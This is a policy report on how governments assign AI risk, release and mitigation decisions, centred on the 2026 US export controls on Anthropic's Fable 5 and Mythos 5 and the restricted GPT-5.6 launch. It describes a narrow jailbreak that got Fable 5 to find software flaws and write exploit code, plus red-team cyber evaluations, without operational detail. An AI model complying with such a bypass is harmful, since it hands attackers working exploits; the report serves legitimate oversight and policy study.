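# Who Decides on AI Safety in National Governments: Risk, Release and Mitigation

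## The decisions a government has to assign, and what makes an assignment clear

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level available at the time. General-purpose means that the same model can write software, answer chemistry questions, draft a contract and operate a computer. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the label "a moving relative benchmark". A model that was at the frontier two years ago is ordinary now. In the United States, the leading developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

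Governments take an interest in AI models because a model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can also use that flaw to break in. They also worry that models could help with biological and chemical weapons, or escape their operators' control. In a pre-deployment evaluation, specialists test a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it. In a cyber evaluation, they might have the model attack a simulated company network, count the intrusions it completes, then switch the safeguards on and look for a way round them (called a jailbreak). The British government does this work through the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American government does it largely through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI). The American centre had conducted more than 40 evaluations by July 2026,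 according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

Somebody still has to decide what to do about an evaluation's results. In June 2026, an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, from Axios, concluded that the United States now had the power and the will to stop a frontier model, but no clear answer on who should make that decision, what evidence should prompt it, or how the public would know it was justified.

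### Three decisions inside one question

A government that asks whether an AI model is too dangerous has three decisions to make. A risk determination is an official finding on whether the model poses a risk above a stated level. A release decision settles whether, when and to whom the developer makes the model available. A mitigation order is an instruction to reduce a risk, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing the model.

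Older industries separate these decisions in a similar way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000, whose users first analyse how likely and how bad a risk is, then evaluate it against criteria they fixed beforehand, then mitigate it until what remains is acceptable. The paper puts the decision to deploy inside the evaluation step. That suits a company, which both judges whether a risk meets the criteria and decides whether to deploy. A government does better to separate those two judgments, because they require different knowledge. Engineers can determine whether a model completed more intrusions than a stated number, but the decision to release it anyway depends on what hospitals, banks and researchers lose by waiting, and people who agree on every test result can disagree about that. For models whose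 parameters anyone can download, the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's adviser on telecommunications policy, recommended much the same sequence of collecting evidence, comparing it with specified thresholds and only then acting.

In practice, the outcome of one decision also doesn't settle the other two. A model may exceed the threshold and still deserve release to a limited group of defenders. Another may fall below the threshold and reach the public without objection, then need a mitigation order six months later because someone has found a jailbreak.

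A government can easily assign one decision and leave another with nobody, as a recent US executive order shows. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), created the category of "covered frontier model" for models with advanced cyber capabilities and made the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for determining the threshold. That is close to a risk determination. But the same section says the order does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance, so no official holds the release decision. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes the result as scaffolding for a mandatory regime that the order itself rules out.

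Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, found that two congressional proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, provide for elaborate oversight but don't require anyone to judge, before a model reaches the public, whether it should be blocked. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill of July 2026, would instead provide for the most drastic kind of mitigation order, letting the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

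### Five roles in each decision

Each of these decisions involves five kinds of work: testing the model, advising on the decision, making it, enforcing it through inspections and fines, and hearing appeals from developers who think it is wrong. Advisers may include an intelligence agency with secret knowledge of attackers or a health ministry worried about hospitals, but the person who makes the decision settles the matter.

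Under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide, with advice from the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Homeland Security would also enforce the order, checking compliance by audit, telemetry or on-site inspection (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*). A developer that objects would have 48 hours to petition the same Secretary for reconsideration. Homeland Security would therefore fill three of the five roles at first, and no one outside the department would review the order unless the developer went to court.

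Combining roles is sometimes reasonable. A small government may have only one team able to test frontier models, and little reason to build three. But drafters need to distinguish carefully between advising and deciding, because a single word can blur the difference. An agency that must consult another has to hear its views, but one that must obtain the other's concurrence gives it a veto. "Coordination" can mean either, and Executive Order 14409 uses both "in consultation with" and "in coordination with" in the sentence that sets up its testing programme.

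### How a developer's decision differs from a government's

Developers routinely make release decisions, and some have been cautious. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding unknown security flaws for a broad release, and gave it to a small number of critical-infrastructure providers so that they could repair their systems first. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, published by Just Security, approved of the choice but expressed alarm that no regulator could have required it and no government could have prevented a broad release.

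A developer can hold back its own model for any reason, including a shortage of computing power, and doesn't have to explain why. It bears the commercial cost of waiting, but outsiders bear most of the harm if it misjudges the risk. A government's decision binds a company that may not agree, so the government needs legal authority to make it, should treat like cases alike, and must give the company some way to contest the decision.

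Companies' published safety policies leave unclear how much risk is acceptable and who decides. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and the frameworks did not make clear who inside the company had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it has committed to in writing, but outsiders still cannot predict its decision or check it afterwards.

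Scholars disagree about how much responsibility to leave with developers. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University draws on Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, who studied private standard-setting on labour and the environment. They concluded that firms lack the independence to monitor themselves and may lack public legitimacy even when they are sincere. Other researchers discussed in the essay would still give developers the main responsibility, because no public body matches their expertise and resources. That argument is strongest for testing. It is weaker as a reason to let developers make the final decision on a release, since they have the most to gain from it.

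### Eight things to settle before the first case

Under most proposals, a government needs some procedure for restricting a model. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, asks for one that is "fair and clearly defined". That phrase is meaningful only if the procedure fixes eight things in advance: the trigger, one named decision-maker, the evidence required, the standard of proof, a deadline and what happens if it is missed, the legal power to act, how the decision can be reviewed, and what the government publishes.

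The trigger is the event that starts the process. Without one, officials choose whom to examine, and a developer cannot tell whether they will examine its next model. The trigger can be a test score, an incident, a date before release or an amount of computing. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets that amount at 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that companies under pressure to launch will rush whatever must happen before release. She would instead assess the most capable models inside each company at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, whether or not a launch is near.

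When a government names a single decision-maker, the developer knows whom to persuade and the public knows whom to blame. An earlier Senate bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have set up one Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409 is vaguer about whom a developer should approach. The NSA Director sets the threshold, but a developer that wants to know whether its model meets it is to "engage the Federal Government". Giving release authority to one executive official also has a drawback, as Sexton points out, because it invites interference from the White House. A board that votes by majority eases that concern and still counts as one decision-maker, since it always produces an answer.

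Evidence and the standard of proof are easy to confuse. The evidence is what must be in the file, such as a test report, a repeat of the test by a second team and the developer's reply. Rules about evidence protect a company from an order based on a rival's phone call. The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be. It determines whether the government would rather risk blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one, and it can reasonably be lower for an order that lasts three days than for one that lasts a year. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government and would let no restriction continue without an independently validated finding, but doesn't say how certain the government must be. A developer also needs to know what it would have to show. In June 2026 the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that "nobody knows what the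 requirements are to get licensed", including the administration.

A deadline can't be relied on to force a decision unless there is a rule for what happens when the agency misses it. That rule also determines who bears the consequences of delay. If a missed deadline counts as permission, the public bears the risk of an overworked office. If it counts as refusal, the developer bears the delay, and an official who would rather not sign anything can block a model by doing nothing. Rasser proposes a 30-day review before release and, for acute threats, a 72-hour emergency review followed by a temporary order and then a written determination within 30 days. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its dates. Executive Order 14409 gave agencies 60 days to design their voluntary framework but set no consequence for lateness, and according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026), the government missed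 the deadline.

The legal power behind a decision matters because a court may ask for it and because it limits the remedy. Just Security argued that a mandatory permit system based on the executive order alone would immediately fail in court, since the president cited no statute that allows one. Relying on powers written for other purposes also causes problems. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered export-control law a plausible basis for the June order but noted that the government had not made its legal basis public, and the Harvard Law Review doubted that export-control law fit. Rasser argues more generally that creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings are separate problems. Ministers need both, because without the authority they have to resort to emergency powers made for something else, and without an evaluator they have no findings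 to support a remedy.

Review of decisions corrects errors and discourages favouritism. It has to be quick, because a company that wins its case a year later has already lost the market. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the Act would let a developer under an emergency order seek an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce must justify the order. The developer could then go to one named federal court in Washington, and from there to the court of appeals above it. The rules should also specify whether the order stays in force during review.

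Finally, publishing the reasons for a decision lets the next developer prepare and lets everyone compare how officials treated two similar models. The published reasons cannot include working instructions for an attack, so an agency has to publish its finding and withhold the details. The Center for American Progress argues for publishing because, under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a new model before an election and refuse the other, and nobody would know. The American government had still not released its framework in October 2026, so Conner (2026) had to ask in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers.

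### An invented case, run twice

Suppose a developer called Alder plans to release a model in 30 days. On day 0 the state laboratory reports that the model, with its safeguards off, completed seven of ten simulated network intrusions without human help. The cyber threshold is five. The table gives the rules in two imaginary countries.

| | Country with one decision-maker | Country with two objectors |
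|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Five or more intrusions out of ten | Concern at either agency |
| Decision-maker | Director of the Model Safety Office | None; the Cyber Agency and the Trade Ministry can each object |
| Evidence | Laboratory report, repeat test, Alder's reply, Cyber Agency's written advice | Whatever each agency gathers |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not that release as planned would seriously help attackers | Unstated |
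| Deadline | Day 20; if it passes, Alder may release as planned | None |
| Legal power | One section of an AI statute | Security law for one agency, export law for the other |
| Review | Tribunal, which must rule in seven days | Courts, once there is a final decision |
| Publication | Reasons within two days, without attack details | Nothing |

In the first country, the Director and Alder receive the report on day 0. By day 6, a second team has repeated the test and again counted seven. With the safeguards on, the model completes two, but then a tester finds a jailbreak that brings the count back to seven. On day 10, Alder replies with a proposed patch and a list of banks and hospitals that want to use the model to check their own systems. On day 13, the Cyber Agency advises a three-month hold.

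On day 18 the Director makes all three decisions. The risk determination is that the model as it stands exceeds the stated level. The release decision is that vetted defenders of critical systems may have the model on day 30, and everyone else may have it once a patched version passes a retest. The mitigation order requires the patch and a year's logs of all cyber-related requests. The Director rejects the three-month hold and gives the reasons publicly. Alder appeals against the wait for general release on day 20 and loses on day 27. The defenders get the model on day 30, the patched version passes on day 38, and general release follows on day 40, so most customers wait ten days longer than planned.

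The Director could still be wrong, for example if there is a second jailbreak that nobody found. But everyone would then know who made the decision and what evidence it was based on, and the same office could reopen it.

In the second country, the laboratory sends its report to both agencies, and each waits to see what the other will do. On day 9 the Trade Ministry writes that it has no objection at present. Alder cannot treat the letter as permission, because the Ministry has no power to grant it. On day 16 the Cyber Agency objects because of the jailbreak and orders Alder to patch the model and keep logs of all cyber-related requests for a year. Alder submits a second version on day 22, but the Ministry's letter covered only the first, so its staff start again. On day 33, after the release date has passed, they order Alder to stop storing foreign customers' requests because they believe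 storing them breaches a trade agreement.

Alder now has two valid but contradictory orders, one from the Ministry to delete the logs and one from the Cyber Agency to keep them. It can obey both only by having no foreign customers. A company that cannot reliably tell its customers' nationality would have to shut out everyone, which neither agency asked for.

Three causes of the delay would remain even if the officials were better-tempered. There is no deadline after which silence counts as an answer. Every change that satisfies one agency creates a new version for the other to review. Alder also has no appeal that would settle the matter, because it could challenge either order in court and win, and the model would still not be cleared.

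The case for giving two agencies a veto is that the second can catch what the first missed. If each agency independently overlooks one dangerous model in five, both will overlook only one in 25 (1/5 × 1/5). But two vetoes also hold up more safe models. If each agency independently objects to one safe model in ten, together they hold up 19% (1 − 0.9²), nearly twice as many as either would alone. In practice, both agencies would read the same laboratory report and would tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain in safety and the extra obstruction would both be smaller than these figures. A government can keep much of the benefit by giving the second agency, instead of a veto, a right to be heard and to refer a disagreement, by a fixed date, to one named superior.

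### Five answers to who should decide

A process can meet all eight requirements and still put the wrong person in charge. Five views compete on who that person should be.

The first view is that developers should decide and government should test, because developers know their models best and officials with a veto may use it to extract political concessions, a danger the James Madison Institute stresses. The second is that security agencies and the head of government should decide, because the relevant knowledge of attackers is secret and there is no time for a hearing in an emergency. The third is that the legislature should write developers' duties into law and a regulator should enforce them, with developers free to release models if they meet those duties. The fourth is that the state should approve each model before release, because a model's parameters can't be withdrawn once they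 are published. The fifth is that government should license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to certify models or their developers, because these bodies would work faster than public agencies and have expertise that agencies struggle to hire.

They disagree most sharply on three points. The first is whether the office that tests models should be independent of the people who decide on them, since a tester who reports to the decision-maker may learn which results the decision-maker wants. The second is whether to publish the criteria and reasons for decisions, since the details that let people check a decision may also help an attacker. The third is who holds authority after release, when the model already has customers and a mitigation order may have to take effect within hours.

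## How the United States decided on three models in June and July 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted three frontier models without using a law written for AI. It put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which are legal restrictions on giving goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed. By 9 July the export controls had ended and GPT-5.6 was generally available.

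The government's letters, the companies' statements and one official's testimony to Congress establish most of what happened. The evidence on who wanted it and why comes mainly from anonymous officials and company insiders, many of whom had reason to favor one side.

### What set off the order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that company staff, the US government, the British AISI and private testers had spent thousands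 of hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower one. It led Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the finding. Accounts differ on how this came about. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites two sources familiar with Amazon who said that Jassy mentioned the finding on a White House call about something else, and that officials suggested taking it to Bessent. Another source, cited in *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), said Amazon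 was answering the administration's request for feedback. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

The White House already distrusted Anthropic. The company had fought the Pentagon over military uses of its models. It had also won government approval for a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing a Washington Post report, write that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. So Amazon's finding may have triggered the order without being its only cause.

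On the morning of Friday 12 June, Bessent met White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to discuss the model, unnamed officials told Cai and Haslett. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat. Amodei argued that the bypass was too specific to matter much. A White House official said that the administration had consulted the NSA on Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Anthropic received the letter imposing export controls at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

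People still dispute how dangerous the bypass was. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight produced the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in showing that the bypass added little danger, but it named the models, so others can check the comparison. More than 80 security specialists signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls* (2026). The NSA's contrary opinion is publicly known only through anonymous officials. Officials could still reasonably have feared that someone would widen a narrow bypass, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't rule that out.

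Officials blamed the company's attitude as much as the flaw. One told Axios that Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway (*They screwed us*, 2026). Another source said that Anthropic at first maintained that the problem wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to act, and the company maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release. A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that Anthropic notified the government several times and heard no objection. No official had the legal power to clear the model, so even explicit approval could not protect Anthropic three days later.

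### Why a rule about foreigners took the models from everyone

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a tool of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Export controls usually appear in published rules that bind everyone, but BIS uses an is-informed letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item.

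Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The licence requirement had no end date, and violating it carried criminal and civil penalties.

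The letter covered every foreign national, including those inside the United States. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it. The letter also treated use of the model over the internet as a release, so a Canadian accountant in Chicago who asked Fable 5 about spreadsheets would have received an unlicensed export. Anthropic's foreign engineers needed a licence as well. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, the company switched both models off for everyone.

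Lutnick apparently intended this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing an unnamed US official, that Amodei called back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline. According to the official, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the government used a rule about foreigners to recall a product from Americans. Anthropic could have complied with the letter by proving that all its customers were American, which would have left the model that worried the government on the market. It was also unclear how evidence that Fable was safe could count under a rule about who might receive it.

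Lawyers at Mayer Brown also found the legal reasoning new in several respects. BIS had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its source code or its weights (the numbers that training produces), as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had issued opinions that using software remotely is not an export when no underlying technology or code is transferred. Congress is considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS may not have it already. BIS had also never used a rule tied to military intelligence in particular countries to require a licence worldwide. But the firm accepted that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military-intelligence services. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order.

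An is-informed letter had the advantage of speed. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well as BIS, but a letter doesn't need those departments' formal agreement, so Lutnick could sign one on the same day that senior officials met. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law required none, according to S&P Global (2026).

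### How access came back

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI (the government's testing centre) and the NSA judged the company's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic eventually trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

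On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 still required a licence. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if the government cared most about knowing the users. A letter of 30 June removed the requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

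It is unclear what satisfied the government. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its opinion is hard to reconcile with the order, but Anthropic is the only source for that opinion. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, computing power for testing, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. In the 26 June letter, Lutnick cited a commitment to work together on standards and releases, so the promises may have mattered as well as the patch.

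Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it serves, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others can find the technique. Anthropic says the Amazon finding would score low on added ability. On 12 June, the two sides argued about whether the bypass was "narrow" without an agreed measure of how narrow was acceptable.

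### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

Two White House offices, Cairncross's and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI had by then been showing the model to the government for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios described the request as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

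The limited release began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that the most capable version had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but had not produced a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI therefore placed the model below the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer.

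OpenAI's public statement presented the arrangement as voluntary, describing partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". However, Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer. The public statement also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer networks.

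On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light after more testing by CAISI (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). OpenAI announced a general launch for 9 July. A White House official rejected the term "green light": "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that decisions on timing and scope rest entirely with the companies, and the president's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing.

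The denial is legally plausible, since no report describes a legal order to OpenAI and the company could in principle have refused. But OpenAI may still have expected a penalty for refusing, because it received the request less than two weeks after Anthropic had declined a similar one and lost its two best models the same evening. At the July hearing, Kessler was asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, and answered that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's pathway.

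### The July reports on control of access

On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use frontier models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reports that partners in Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval. One of CNBC's sources expected the decisions to go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearing house for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

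Quartz (2026) worded the same report more cautiously, saying the administration was "moving to take control" of these decisions, which is closer to what the evidence supports. The report concerned lists of partners with early or special access, and by then anyone could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Approving partners wasn't entirely new either, since officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations in the spring. Lutnick's letter of 26 June confirms that the government chose who could have Mythos 5. The claim that Gold Eagle would do so for future models comes from a single anonymous source.

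### Who signed and who settled it

Commerce formally made the decision, as Lutnick signed the letters and BIS supplied the legal power. But the official who spoke to Axios said that Lutnick acted at President Trump's direction, and Quartz (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that Trump personally authorised the restriction and chose Lutnick to coordinate the response. The two reports agree, but they may share a source.

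Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* goes further, describing the decision as only "technically" Commerce's and as the outcome of a struggle among people the president listened to. It lists Wiles, Bessent, several business leaders and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left as White House AI adviser in March but still advised the president from outside. It gives Lutnick a smaller part. Outsiders can't verify a ranking of influence like this, but other reporting supports parts of it. Amazon took its warning to the Treasury, even though Bessent did not directly oversee AI testing. According to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026), Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent's allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

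Individual officials did not necessarily want the same thing throughout. Bessent helped raise the alarm, and he and Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access, according to Transformer. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, who had worked closely with Sacks, argued for terms that industry would prefer.

CAISI's role is less clear. When the House committee asked whether BIS had done its own analysis before the order, Kessler said CAISI was the office that assesses models. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline and that the results had little influence. Both accounts could be true if CAISI assessed the model and others decided what to do about it. CAISI seems to have had more influence in the negotiations that followed, when it and the NSA reportedly sent Anthropic back to make further fixes.

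The decision to restore access to the models is even harder to attribute to one person or agency. The official told Axios that "various agency heads" gradually approved the changes before access resumed. Nobody has published a list of the agency heads whose approval Anthropic needed.

### The episode against the eight requirements

The table scores both cases on what a government should settle before its first decision.

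| Requirement | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Not met: a competitor's report, with no threshold fixed beforehand | Not met: "Mythos-like" capability, according to an anonymous source |
| One decision-maker | Partly met: Lutnick signed, but several agency heads reportedly had to approve the return | Not met: two White House offices asked, and Lutnick wanted every relevant agency's approval |
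| Evidence | Not met: Anthropic had only a verbal account when the order came | Not met: CAISI ran tests, but no rule fixed which ones |
| Standard of proof | Partly met: "unacceptable risk" of diversion, a test for exports and not for safety | Not met |
| Deadline | Not met: 90 minutes for the company, none for the government | Not met: OpenAI hoped for "a couple of weeks" |
| Legal power | Partly met: two provisions cited, both contested | Not met: a request, with no legal power cited |
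| Review | Partly met: a licence application or a lawsuit, neither with a fast timetable | Not met: no order to appeal against |
| Publication | Not met: the press obtained the letters, and they gave few reasons | Not met: the White House denied that it had made a decision |

Amazon is both an investor in Anthropic and a competitor, and its warning may have been sincere. The problem is that nobody could have predicted the trigger. An unnamed administration official told Axios that models at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government, but developers can't measure their next models against a threshold known only from that remark.

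OpenAI's case scores worse than Anthropic's, even though the government treated OpenAI more gently. Anthropic at least received a signed letter. The government only made a request of OpenAI, so it cited no statute, made no finding and issued no order that a court could examine.

In the administration's defense, it had no finished procedure to follow. Trump had signed the executive order only ten days before the letter to Anthropic, and the testing framework wasn't due until August. One White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied". Officials who believed that attackers were about to gain a powerful tool had good reason to act within a day, and a temporary order would have been defensible under most proposals for emergency powers. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the administration's failure to give Anthropic a written account of the flaw, then or in the following days.

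Most of the critics wanted the government to have some power. Anthropic itself wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent, fair process set in statute and grounded in technical facts. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* also favoured government oversight of truly dangerous models, but called this intervention the worst version of a licensing regime because officials acted arbitrarily and after customers had come to depend on the product. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objected that the executive order gave Commerce only a consultative role in designing the tests. That objection shows how poorly the order and the letter were coordinated, but it doesn't make the letter unlawful, because Commerce's export powers come from a different source.

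Sacks, by contrast, objected to the restrictions themselves. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks wrote that the restrictions endangered the strategy of winning a global AI race through innovation. The article also cites two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had already caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, holding back an American model provides less protection than officials hoped, and hospitals and banks still cannot use it to defend themselves.

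BIS could fix some of these faults without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that, once the government knows which technical features concern it, BIS could publish a control in its existing category for newly identified technologies. Every developer could then see what triggers the control before building a model that meets it. Kessler told the House committee to expect more rules on frontier releases, but also doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

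## The view that developers should decide and government should test

On this view, the company that built a model decides whether to release it. Government specialists test the model beforehand, tell the company what they found and warn the people who may need to prepare. No official has the power to stop a company that goes ahead against advice, so the company answers to its customers and the courts instead.

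In May 2026, five weeks before the export controls on Fable 5, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed a practical version of this view. Developers would give the government a short, fixed period with each powerful new model, and the arrangement would stay voluntary. Dean Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, and Kevin Frazier runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas.

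### The case for leaving the decision with the developer

A developer spends months with a model before any outsider sees it. Its engineers have watched the training, know which safeguards failed, and can retrain the model when a test finds a fault. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump made a rougher version of this argument in September, telling reporters that models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. Ball and Frazier worry about the same gap in knowledge, because laboratories know what a model can do weeks or months before the people who have to defend against it. But sharing information earlier would narrow that gap without requiring a government veto.

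A veto also invites favouritism. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects a vetting office to fall under the influence of the industry or the president. It compares such an office to the Food and Drug Administration, which it believes could order extra reviews of a drug for political reasons. The temptation is greater with chatbots because they produce speech. An official who dislikes what a model writes about the government could block its release and cite a cyber risk.

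The events of June gave Cato its best evidence. Cato concluded that companies that skip the supposedly voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, and that the arrangement is in some ways worse than open licensing because nobody can trace or dispute the decisions. But it then asked Congress for a statutory regime limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators. Its evidence is therefore mainly a case against giving officials undefined discretion. A narrow veto with published criteria and a quick appeal would avoid much of the criticism.

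Officials with a veto also have reason to wait. If a released model helps someone shut down a hospital, people will ask who approved it. But hardly anyone will blame an official who holds the model back for three months, even if the hospital loses the chance to use it to find its own security flaws.

Ball and Frazier add a legal argument that applies only to the United States. They looked for a statute that would let the president compel testing and found none that fit well. The likeliest was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden had used in 2023 to require AI testing. Title I lets a president give defence contracts priority, Title III offers loans and grants for critical goods, and Title VII allows the government to gather information, such as by inspecting a company's books. None of these clearly covers making a company hand over an unreleased model. The argument was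 reasonable, but it protected companies less than one might have hoped, because when the administration did act, it used export-control law, which was not on their shortlist.

Their own plan needs no new law and gives no agency the power to delay a release. A developer gives CAISI its model two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI finds that the model would expose hospitals, utilities or local governments to attack, it tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. CISA's director can then use an existing emergency fund to pay for strengthening those networks and searching them for flaws and intruders.

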